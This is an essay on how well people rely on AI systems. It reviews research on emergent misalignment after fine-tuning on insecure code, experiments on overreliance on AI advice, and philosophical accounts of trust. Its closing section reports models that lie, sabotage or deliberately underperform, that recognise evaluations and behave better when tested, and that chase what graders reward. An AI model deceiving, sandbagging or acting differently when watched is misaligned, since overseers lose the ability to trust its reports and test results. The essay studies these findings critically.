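Researchers can investigate such connections in AI models by changing one kind of behaviour and observing what else changes. In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the language model GPT-4o. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that they used 6,000 examples, all of insecure computer code. In these examples, the user had not asked for insecure code and the assistant did not warn about it.

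Betley and colleagues then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. According to Nadaf, 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with only 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance.

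*Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the effect did not appear in control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So the effect seemed to depend on the apparent purpose of the code, not just on its flaws. Similarly, an importer should worry more about her translator's other work if he softened a clause deliberately than if he misread it.

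Later studies complicate the picture. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning was broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would be affected. In one 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf identified an internal pattern that four unrelated subjects shared before any fine-tuning. Suppressing it during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to the original model produced them at rates of up to 45.4 per cent. This suggests a common cause for different kinds of bad conduct, but suppressing the pattern also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Nadaf also did not reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and its educational version. Training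 on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and training on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time.

Misalignment can also be confined to particular contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested common remedies, such as mixing harmless examples into the training data. The resulting models gave few or no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers made the questions resemble the insecure-code examples, GPT-4o models trained on such mixtures gave misaligned answers in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, even when only 20 per cent of the training data was insecure code. The educational version also produced misalignment in one model when the questions contained similar cues, which the original study had not found. These contexts resemble Badhwar's domains, but their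 boundaries depend on similarity to the training data rather than on the importance of an area of life.

The most detailed evidence about which kinds of bad conduct go together comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, they calculated

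shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model whose rate of deceptive answers rises from 50 to 75 per cent has a shift of 0.5, because it has moved halfway to the worst possible rate. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the shifts ranged from 0.565 for the most susceptible model to 0.001 for the least. The lowest figure may be weak evidence about that model's character, since the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged.

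Some models became worse in many ways at once, but others did not. Gemma-4-31B, for example, had an average shift of 0.425 for deception and no more than 0.066 for anything else. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions from the original study. In 68 per cent of pairs, the shifts for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The eight questions were a fair guide to how much a model had changed overall, but a poor guide to whether it had become deceptive. Other language models judged the answers, and the researchers trained each combination only once, so the exact figures could change.

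These results are evidence that some kinds of bad conduct are correlated in some models. Correlations, however strong, cannot establish standard unity, which implies that anyone who lacks one virtue lacks them all, because that thesis is about what it takes to have a virtue. A single round of training can make two behaviours worse without either depending on the other, just as a sleepless night can make a translator both careless and rude. It is also disputed whether language models have the motives that virtues require on the responsibilist conception.

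The importer can use the correlations anyway. If she learns that her translation program invents test results when it writes code, she has some reason to be more suspicious of the contracts it translates. But she can't conclude much if it reports test results honestly, because these experiments made models worse in one respect and did not show that good conduct spreads in the same way.

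## How stable and how accurate are people's habits of reliance?

An importer who phoned every referee last month may phone none this month because she slept badly or because a translator's website looks professional. If such things regularly change how much she relies on people, she lacks the stable disposition that an intellectual virtue requires. Some philosophers think most people's thinking is similarly unstable.

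### The situationist challenge

Situationists hold that features of people's situations, often trivial ones, explain what they do better than character traits can. They first made this case against theories of moral virtue. Mark Alfano, in *Expanding the situationist challenge to responsibilist virtue epistemology* (2012), extended it to knowledge with three claims that cannot all be true:

- Many people know quite a lot.
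- Knowledge is true belief that people acquire and keep by exercising responsibilist virtues.
- Most people's intellectual traits are not virtues, because trivial features of the situation influence them too much.

Alfano concludes that responsibilists are wrong about what knowledge is. In *Expanding the situationist challenge to reliabilism about inference* (2014), he makes a parallel argument against reliabilists, claiming that people form most of their inferred beliefs through heuristics, or mental shortcuts, rather than through intellectual virtues.

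A virtue theorist might answer that people have narrower traits, and that perhaps the importer is reliably careful with short contracts on quiet mornings. Olin and Doris (2014), in *Vicious minds*, raise a difficulty for this answer, which Axtell describes as a trade-off between normative appeal and empirical adequacy. The importer may well have the narrow trait, but it isn't much of an excellence, and perhaps nobody has the general carefulness with sources that would be one.

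### An experiment that did not replicate

In a 2007 study by Adam Alter and colleagues, something as trivial as the legibility of the type seemed to determine how carefully students reasoned. The researchers gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the students who read the problems in clear type, 90 per cent got at least one wrong, compared with 35 per cent of those who read them in faint, hard-to-read type.

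It probably didn't. In 2015, Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found that the type had no effect on how many problems people solved.

Other situationist evidence has had similar trouble. Alfano acknowledges in *A plague on both your houses* that the most disturbing studies replicate poorly or not at all. In these studies, something irrelevant, such as a subliminal reminder of physical cold, changes how people behave. Virtue theorists can easily explain why someone gives in to temptation, but not why a reminder of cold would make someone unkind. By 2017 Alfano recommended suspending judgement on the challenge to responsibilism, but he still thought the challenge to reliabilism stood, since it draws on separate research into heuristics.

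In *Epistemic Situationism*, Alfano replies to several objections, including the objection that knowledge doesn't require virtuous dispositions. If that's right, people could still have knowledge, but it wouldn't follow that they have any virtues. But relying well could be a virtue even if few people have it, as long as some people can acquire it.

Another objection appeals to the personality theory that people respond in stable ways to situations as they interpret them. An importer might always check the work of translators who seem nervous and never check the work of those who seem charming. Her behavior would look erratic to someone who recorded only how often she checks, but it follows a stable pattern. That pattern is still not a virtue, because charm is poor evidence of accuracy.

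Advice, unlike the typeface it appears in, is usually some evidence about the question. Experiments on AI advice therefore test whether people give relevant evidence the right weight, rather than whether irrelevant things sway them.

### When the AI is wrong on purpose

Many people who don't know an answer will say so if nobody offers them one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested what happens when an AI system offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were given six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that few texts mention, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

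In the first experiment (1a), participants in the AI group could ask the model each question. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in the second (1b) the researchers showed wrong answers they had recorded earlier. Experiments 2 to 4 added a version with money at stake. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
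|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned correct answers they would otherwise have given.

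People with access to AI were also much more confident. In experiment 2, with no money at stake, participants without AI reported an average confidence of 29.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 and got 28 per cent of the questions right. Participants with AI reported an average confidence of 75.9 and got only 10 per cent right. If we read the scale as a probability, the confidence of participants without AI was about right on average. Putting money at stake narrowed the gap for participants with AI only slightly, to an average confidence of 73.5 with 17 per cent of answers right.

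When money was at stake, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing by declining to answer. Answering was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above half. The figures for experiment 3 imply that participants with access to AI lost about 6 cents per question, while those without it lost about half a cent.

Participants did respond to the money. In experiment 3, those with access to AI asked for its advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27, and they declined to answer more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that this access would weaken the effect of money on declining, but they found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

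Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know", because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Suppose someone has found that chatbots get about 80 per cent of film questions right. She can expect to earn 6 cents by following the advice and nothing by declining. Her reliance fits her evidence, even though she will lose money in this experiment.

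Experiment 4 gives some sign that people relied on the advice more than their own evidence supported. Everyone in the AI group saw the same kind of advice, yet twice as many of their answers were right when money was at stake. Some participants apparently had grounds for doubting the advice but used them only when they had a financial incentive. The researchers didn't record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere, which money might have encouraged. But in experiments 3 and 4, money did not improve accuracy among participants without AI, who could also have looked up the answers.

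The experiments can't show how often people rely too much on AI in ordinary use, because they used advice that was nearly always wrong, and ordinary AI advice isn't that bad. When the researchers tried the questions on three newer models, all three failed on the hardest but were often right on the others. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. An importer who asks a good program about a common clause may do well to rely on its answer instead of saying "I don't know".

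### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven problems similar to the bat-and-ball problem, along with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. People with it solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong ones 79.8 per cent of the time. People with the chatbot had an average confidence of 77.0 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent for people without it, although about half of its answers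 were wrong. In a second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per problem made people less accurate, but their results still depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it. In their combined data, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer gave it as their own 73.2 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave count all these cases as surrender.

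This count is probably too high. The chatbot's wrong answer was one that people are often tempted to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents didn't give up a better judgement when the chatbot gave the same answer. Others may have thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. If the researchers had asked for an answer before showing the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews, they could have identified the people who changed their minds. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence that wrong advice misled some people who would otherwise have been right.

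### Relying too little

People also reject good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and paid them for each correct answer. All of the students saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right, and three of the four groups saw something more.

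| What students saw | Followed correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Got right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| plus its probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| plus an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| plus a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

A student who copied every answer from the AI would have scored 60 per cent. The students who saw only its answers did worse because they sometimes relied on it too little. They rejected 37.5 per cent of its correct answers, which lowered their score by 22.5 percentage points, and they regained only 11 points by correcting its mistakes. They also relied on it too much in other cases, since they left most of its mistakes uncorrected. The students may not have been unreasonable, though, because they couldn't tell in advance that copying would beat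 their own judgement.

In an earlier part of the research, 27 students solved visual puzzles before and after seeing an AI system's answer. When the two answers differed, students with the lowest confidence in their own answer switched 81.8 per cent of the time, and those with the highest confidence 35.9 per cent. Switching less when confident is sensible if people's confidence tracks their accuracy, but an importer who is confident in a mistaken view of translators will tend to ignore good advice about them.

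### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

Designers have tried to improve reliance by having systems explain their answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI system even when it was wrong, and were no more useful than showing how confident the system was. *In Search of Verifiability* reported that most later studies also found no such advantage.

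The LSAT results are an exception. Students who saw a language model's explanation followed more of its correct answers and corrected more of its mistakes. They were the only group to beat the AI, possibly because a student can check a verbal explanation against the question. The importer couldn't do this if her program explained the foreign grammar of a clause.

However, each group had only 20 students, and the experiment needs repeating. The paper also gives identical test statistics for two different outcomes, accuracy and the correction of mistakes, so at least one is probably a copying error.

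With visual puzzles, the same kind of explanation brought no such benefit. Another 100 students solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles without help and between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent with an AI system that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw its probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent of its mistakes, while those who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2 per cent. According to the revision of August 2026, the differences between the AI groups in correcting mistakes were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The two groups also saw answers from different AI systems. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that showing probabilities helps people correct mistakes, though it was too small to rule that out.

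Showing a system's uncertainty can help only if the system tends to be less certain when it is wrong. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers a very high probability, and students who saw its probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answers. How a system expresses its uncertainty matters too. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, especially when the explanations were long. Matching the style of the explanations to the model's confidence made people better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

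A system can also set out evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one, an approach researchers call evaluative AI. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared it with conventional explanations in a task where people chose which legal provision some online content might violate. When the AI made a mistake, people who used the evaluative version chose the correct provision 28 percentage points more often than those given conventional explanations. The importer could ask her translator for something similar, such as the two most plausible readings of a clause and the words that support each.

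### Do improvements last?

Feedback seems to help people distinguish good advice from bad. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They followed the chatbot's right answers 92.2 per cent of the time and its wrong ones 57.7 per cent of the time. For participants who received neither money nor feedback, the rates were 87.6 and 80.0 per cent. The first group did not reject more of the right answers, so they had not simply become more suspicious of the chatbot.

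Even so, those who received money and feedback solved only 45.5 per cent of the problems when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent on a problem they attempted without one. The researchers always combined feedback with payment, so their results don't show the effect of either alone. The importer can take more care when an order is large, but she seldom gets feedback.

Knowing more about AI may not be enough to calibrate people's reliance on it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), people did better on LSAT questions with an AI system's help but overestimated their scores. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a course on AI would make anyone's self-assessment worse. But an importer who understands how translation programs work shouldn't assume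 that this makes her good at judging their output.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether improvements last or carry over to new tasks. Shaw and Nave gave people one session with one kind of problem. Cohen and colleagues used two kinds of task, but with separate groups of students. Longer use of AI could even make people worse at noticing mistakes. Shaw and Nave cite research from 2025 in which doctors who had got used to AI assistance during colonoscopies performed worse without it.

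Better evidence of lasting improvement comes from forecasting. In "Developing Expert Political Judgment" (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues described four years of tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of political events. Those who had taken a training course of less than an hour in probabilistic reasoning had Brier scores 6 to 11 per cent better than those who hadn't. The questions covered many subjects, so people seem able to acquire a fairly general habit of giving well-calibrated estimates. But the forecasters eventually found out what happened, and they were estimating the chances of events rather than deciding how much to risk on a source.

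### A disposition, or behaviour in one task?

Most of these results are averages over groups of people in a single session, whereas an intellectual virtue belongs to one person across many situations. When the share of declined answers falls from 36 to 6 per cent, we can't tell what any one participant would do with a different tool, or next month. Marcoccia and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken part in their earlier experiments, which avoids contaminating the results but means they never observed the same person twice.

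Some findings point to lasting differences between people. In Shaw and Nave's combined data, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to be misled by wrong advice. Wrong advice was less likely to mislead those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or who said they enjoyed thinking hard. But participants answered the questions about trust after solving the problems, so the task may have affected their answers.

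One session could reveal little about a person even if she had a very stable disposition. Seymour Epstein made this point against situationists in 1979, arguing that single actions are poor measures of a trait but averages over many actions are much better. Suppose that how carefully people check one translation has a correlation of only 0.2 with how carefully they check another. The correlation between their averages over two separate sets of twenty translations is then

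(20 × 0.2) ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 0.83

A situationist who looked only at pairs of translations would see almost no consistency, even though the averages show a great deal.

This reply is better evidence that traits exist than that they are virtues. A high correlation means that importers who check more than others this year will probably do so next year, but all of them might still check far too little. An importer who is careful on average may still fail to check the one order that could ruin her.

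The experiments on AI advice suggest a habit that may be stable but badly calibrated. In every version of the film experiments, people nearly stopped declining to answer once advice was available, whether or not they had to ask for it and whether or not money was at stake. An importer with this habit would predictably take whatever English version she was given, and adjust only a little when the order was large.

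To find out whether anyone relies well as a matter of character, researchers would have to follow the same people for months. They would need to vary the sources, the stakes and the evidence available about each source, and judge people's reliance by that evidence instead of by whether the source turned out to be right. The importers in such a study should also not know which of their contracts belong to it, because they might be more careful than usual if they knew they were being watched.

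## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

Carter and McCraw wrote mainly about trusting people, but many participants in these experiments took advice from a chatbot. If nobody can trust a chatbot, it is unclear whether accounts of trusting well apply to people who use one.

### The argument from goodwill and responsibility

Suppose the importer's translation program gets a clause wrong and she loses an order. She might demand a refund from the company that sells it, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by the program. According to Durán and Pozzi's *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), Mark Ryan, Joshua Hatherley and others conclude that trusting an AI system is a category mistake, like asking what a number weighs.

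The argument starts from the usual view that trust is reliance plus something else. The extra element may be an assumption of goodwill, in which case someone who trusts a friend with a secret assumes that she will keep it because she cares, and not just to avoid trouble. It may instead be a normative expectation, in which case he thinks that she ought to keep the secret and would deserve blame for revealing it. A translation program has no motives and cannot deserve blame, so on either view the importer can rely on it but not trust it.

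On a less demanding view, trusting someone just means judging that they are likely enough to do what one needs. People can trust AI systems in this sense, but Ryan objects that this is only reliance. The view does not explain why people feel betrayed when trust fails but merely disappointed when reliance does. Some opponents add that people *should* not trust AI systems, because doing so could let developers shift responsibility for failures onto the systems.

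Durán and Pozzi also try to show that reliability is not enough for trust. Two researchers reported in 2016 that a neural network could tell criminals from other people by their facial features with about 95 per cent accuracy. Durán and Pozzi argue that even if that figure is right, a judge could not trust the network, because sentencing people for the shape of their faces would be unjust. But that injustice is an equally strong reason for the judge not to *rely* on the network. People rely on a source for some purpose, and an accurate source can be unfit for that purpose whether or not it has goodwill.

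The category-mistake argument is persuasive if trust always involves goodwill or responsibility. Some philosophers reply that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency, or even commitments. A chatbot can write that it is committed to accuracy and apologise for a mistake, but it could do both because it was trained on text by people who make commitments and apologise. Another reply is that one kind of trust requires neither goodwill nor responsibility.

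### Ropes, calendars and not asking

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust that people can have towards a rope as well as a doctor. To trust something to do a job, in his sense, is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. This attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will perform with a disposition to turn aside questions about whether to accept this.

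Nguyen imagines a beginner at rock climbing who has read that modern ropes do not break in normal use. Halfway up the wall, her life depends on the rope, but she cannot stop worrying about it. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has beginners jump repeatedly from a little above their last anchor until falling bores them. The beginner relied on the rope from the start, with good reason, but she trusts it only once she can forget about it and think about the climb.

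Something similar happened to Nguyen in reverse. After another driver lost control and hit his car head-on, he could no longer put other drivers out of his mind. One might call this anxiety rather than a loss of trust, but either way, he relied on other drivers just as much as before and thought no worse of the average driver.

Nguyen also explains why people feel betrayed by things. People say that their memory or their hands have betrayed them, although neither promised anything. He thinks they feel this way because they had treated these as working parts of themselves, as they can also come to treat a phone or a car. He does not think that objects deserve moral criticism, and he offers his account as an addition to those based on goodwill or commitment. If he is right, the category-mistake argument rules out only one form of trust in AI.

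Nguyen's account fits the way people use familiar technology. He goes to whatever appointments his online calendar lists, and when it lists none, he assumes he has nowhere to be. In a shop, he buys whatever is on the list he shares with his spouse in an online document, without wondering whether the software has lost an item. The calendar would save him little effort if he tried to remember every appointment to check it. Similarly, an importer who translates forty emails a day can't question each translation and still get much work done.

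### Habit and calibration

The attitude saves effort because it resists evidence. On Nguyen's account, a person who trusts a source will reconsider whether to trust it only for reasons much stronger than those that would ordinarily count against believing the source. This conflicts with calibration, because several pieces of weak evidence can together justify lower confidence.

Suppose the importer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her program has become unreliable. She then notices an odd sentence that is twice as likely to appear if it has. Her estimate should rise to about 2 per cent, a change too small to matter much on its own. But after ten such sentences, if they are independent, her estimate should be about 91 per cent, because each sentence doubles the odds, taking them from 1:99 to 1,024:99. If she had ignored each sentence, her estimate would still be 1 per cent.

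The importer can avoid some of this conflict. Nguyen allows that people may reason carefully before they trust something, and that strong enough evidence can end their trust. They can also question a source in general while accepting what it delivers each time. In his example, a scientist who studies the failings of memory still acts on her own memory of when her doctor's appointment is. The importer could likewise have a bilingual reader check a sample of her translations every month and not think about the program in between. If a check would take more time or money than it would save, calibrating her reliance gives her a reason not to check.

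But she has to decide in advance what will make her ask again, such as an unfamiliar kind of contract, an order above a certain size, or a new version of the software. Nguyen points out that Google Search could change without its users knowing, and the importer's good experience with her program may likewise come from a version that no longer exists. If the company doesn't announce its updates, her monthly sample is her only protection.

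Nguyen calls people technologically gullible if they build new technology into their lives too readily, even if they believe nothing false. Someone who buys a fitness tracker may end up exercising for the sake of its scores. Or the importer's program might start to highlight the "key terms" of each contract, and she might get used to reading only those. She may then miss the clause about breakage, even if every highlighted clause is accurate. The usual measures of overreliance would not detect this, because she has not accepted any wrong answers.

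### Can one distrust a program?

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, asks which concept of trust it would be best for people to use. He thinks that either a concept restricted to agents or a broader one like Nguyen's would work well if everybody used it consistently. Ryan worries that people may instead speak of trusting AI while still associating trust with goodwill and responsibility, and so misjudge what the systems can do and let companies escape blame. Viehoff doubts that this confusion is common. He cites evidence that people willing to judge whether AI systems are trustworthy are no more likely to hold them fully morally responsible.

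He also argues that if trusting a program is a mistake because it is not an agent, so is distrusting it, and the importer can only decline to rely on it. Viehoff considers this a serious loss when large companies supply technology that is hard to understand and people have little choice about using it. Distrust can involve anger and resentment, which help people keep their distance. Expressing distrust publicly may also lead designers to do better, an effect Viehoff compares to that of therapeutic trust. But if only agents can be distrusted, a company can dismiss such complaints as a category mistake.

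Viehoff doesn't reach a final verdict, partly because it is hard to predict what would happen if people changed how they use the word "trust". His argument shows that people need ways to be vigilant and to complain, but they may not need to distrust programs to do either. An importer with only one program available can rely on it and still question everything it produces. If it fails, she can complain that the company has broken an obligation, as the owner of a car with faulty brakes would. Blaming the company for a fault nobody could have foreseen may be unfair, but resenting the program would be no more reasonable.

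Viehoff sees some advantage in Philip Nickel's intermediate view. On this view, people trust a system when they give it discretion over something they value and expect it to serve its purpose, but they direct any blame at its designers.

### Reliance first

Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, takes reliance as basic and treats trust as a quantity that all reliance has to some degree, rather than as reliance plus something else. He thinks people want their reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. Reliance is efficient when it doesn't waste time and effort, and he calls it calibrated when people rely on a system because of what it can actually do.

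Ferrario imagines Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but only Bob keeps consulting its documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His reliance is as appropriate as theirs but less efficient, and Ferrario concludes that Bob trusts the system less. On this account, trust falls as people put more resources into monitoring and rises with the gain they expect from relying.

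Researchers could study trust in this sense without first deciding whether AI systems have goodwill, though Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the model systematically. The model also seems to give odd results. An importer who cannot afford any checks does no monitoring, which under the model should raise her trust in the program even if she thinks poorly of it. And if one order carries ten times the profit and ten times the possible loss of another, she can expect ten times the gain from relying on the program. Under the model, she would then trust it more with the larger order, although her opinion of it is the same.

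These problems concern only what Ferrario says about trust. One can ask whether reliance is appropriate, efficient and calibrated without mentioning trust. But Ferrario recognises that Bob usually can't tell whether a prediction is correct when he has to act on it. If Bob could, he wouldn't need the system. He therefore needs other evidence that the system is fit to rely on.

### Evidence about a process

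Many people think that this evidence should come from seeing how the system works, which is the demand for transparency. Durán and Pozzi contrast it with computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed for computer simulations in 2018 and later work extended to medical AI. On this theory, people can have good reason to believe a system's output because it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody can see inside the system. Durán and Pozzi list three kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

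- Technical performance: how accurate and robust the system is, and whether the methods of testing it suit its purpose.
- Scientific practice: how well its design and data reflect established knowledge in the field.
- Social scrutiny: how its outputs fare in debate, replication and independent testing.

A machine-learning system from BenevolentAI identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might make herpes infections more common in some patients, and the team using the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it to those patients. The debate gave doctors a better idea of when to act on the system's suggestion, although nobody had traced how the system arrived at it.

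The importer can look for similar evidence about her translation program. She can find out how often it makes mistakes with contracts in the manufacturer's language, whether its developers used legal texts to develop it, and what professional translators think of it. She doesn't need to understand neural networks to do this, though she has to take other people's word for most of it.

Under the theory, a system is reliable if it consistently produces outputs of scientific value "more often than not". This standard is much too low for an importer who should skip a €4 check only when the chance of an error is below 4 per cent. Durán and Pozzi also warn that people who can find only a few of the relevant indicators may give those few too much weight. They ask whether doctors may keep relying on a generally reliable system after it misses one patient's cancer. A single miss need not stop them,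 since even a very good system will sometimes be wrong, but they should find out whether it is wrong more often about a particular kind of patient.

Transparency can help answer questions of this sort. One technique measures how much each input influences a system's output. In an example that Durán and Pozzi discuss, a program classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income. This was surprising because he had $14,000 in capital gains, and only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 were in that category. The analysis attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, although one might have suspected that his origins explained it.

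Durán and Pozzi have two main objections to relying on transparency. First, an explanation of how a system reached its answer may be mistaken, or slanted towards the interests of whoever produced it, and checking it with a second explanatory tool raises the same question about that tool. Second, even a correct explanation doesn't show that the answer is right. (Durán is defending a theory he helped to found.)

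The second objection is correct, but the regress in the first can stop early. Researchers can test an explanatory tool on simple programs whose workings they already know, then rely on it as they would on any other tested instrument. A computational reliabilist can accept this and so treat explanations as further evidence about whether a process is reliable.

The importer may need such evidence because two programs that work very differently can have the same record. Suppose that in every contract reviewers used to test her program, the seller bears the loss from breakage. The program would get a perfect score on that clause whether it translated the original or produced the usual English sentence every time. If a bilingual reader swaps "buyer" and "seller" in the original and the English stays the same, the importer learns that the program isn't translating the clause, which more contracts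 of the usual kind could not have shown her. This test doesn't require seeing inside the program, so she can accept reliabilism without giving up every form of transparency.

### Replacing "trust" with "reliance"

Most of Carter's account of skill still works if we replace "trust" with "reliance". The importer's reliance on a program can succeed because she chose it competently or because she was lucky. She can know where her competence ends or, like Mr X, overestimate it, and she can decline to rely on the program when success would be luck. But she should ask what the program's developers rewarded in training and whether their company profits from overstating the program's accuracy, rather than what a translator would gain by betraying her.

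Therapeutic trust applies less well to AI systems. A teenager may become more responsible because someone trusts him with a car, but a translation program doesn't become more accurate because the importer depends on it. If she reports its mistakes, the company may improve it, but she could report them without relying on the program for any order.

McCraw's account of character needs more revision. Of his four conditions for trust, only dependence is essential to reliance. The importer can act on a translation that she doesn't believe, or read a thermometer that isn't communicating with her. Dropping the other three is an improvement, since the confidence condition excluded some people who rely well. The features that made McCraw's trait look like a virtue remain, since they belong to the person, not the source. The importer can want the truth, and avoid both credulity and excessive suspicion,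 whether she is dealing with a translator or a program.

Faulkner's ethical virtue of trust is lost when the source is a program, since it involves thinking well of someone and presuming that he will respond to one's need. Some ethical limits on doubt disappear too. The importer wrongs a translator if she doubts him out of prejudice about where he comes from, but she presumably can't wrong a program by doubting it, and she can test it secretly as often as she likes.

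She can still wrong other people by how she relies on a program. Durán and Pozzi mention NarxCare, software widely used in the United States that gives doctors a score for a patient's risk of misusing opioids. A doctor who relies on the score too heavily may refuse to believe a patient who is in pain.

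## How should one rely on AI systems that testing cannot settle?

The importer can secretly test her translation program as often as she likes, but the results help her only if the program works the same way when nobody is testing it. That is a fair assumption about a simple program, but it is less safe with the most capable AI systems, which can sometimes detect that a task is a test. Suppose she is considering using one of these systems to translate her contracts, summarise her paperwork and pay her suppliers.

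### Why tests can leave the question open

In 2025, the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models not to act covertly, for example by lying, sabotaging work or deliberately underperforming. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that, across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

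Such models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. After the training, o3 mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 4.5 per cent of cases, up from 2.3 per cent, and o4-mini did so in 5.5 per cent, up from 0.9 per cent. Further experiments with o3 showed that reasoning about being evaluated makes covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests. The remarks are too rare to explain most of it, since they became only 2.2 percentage points more common in o3 while covert actions fell by 12.6 points. But a model could presumably recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody can count those cases by reading its reasoning.

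Making models more capable seems to make this worse. In a separate OpenAI training run without safety training, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that the reinforcement learning behind commercial models (training that rewards outputs a grader scores highly) makes them more inclined to do whatever they believe the grader rewards. Like the translator who is careful only when he expects a check, such a model could pass a long series of tests it recognises, and this would give people little reason to rely on it elsewhere.

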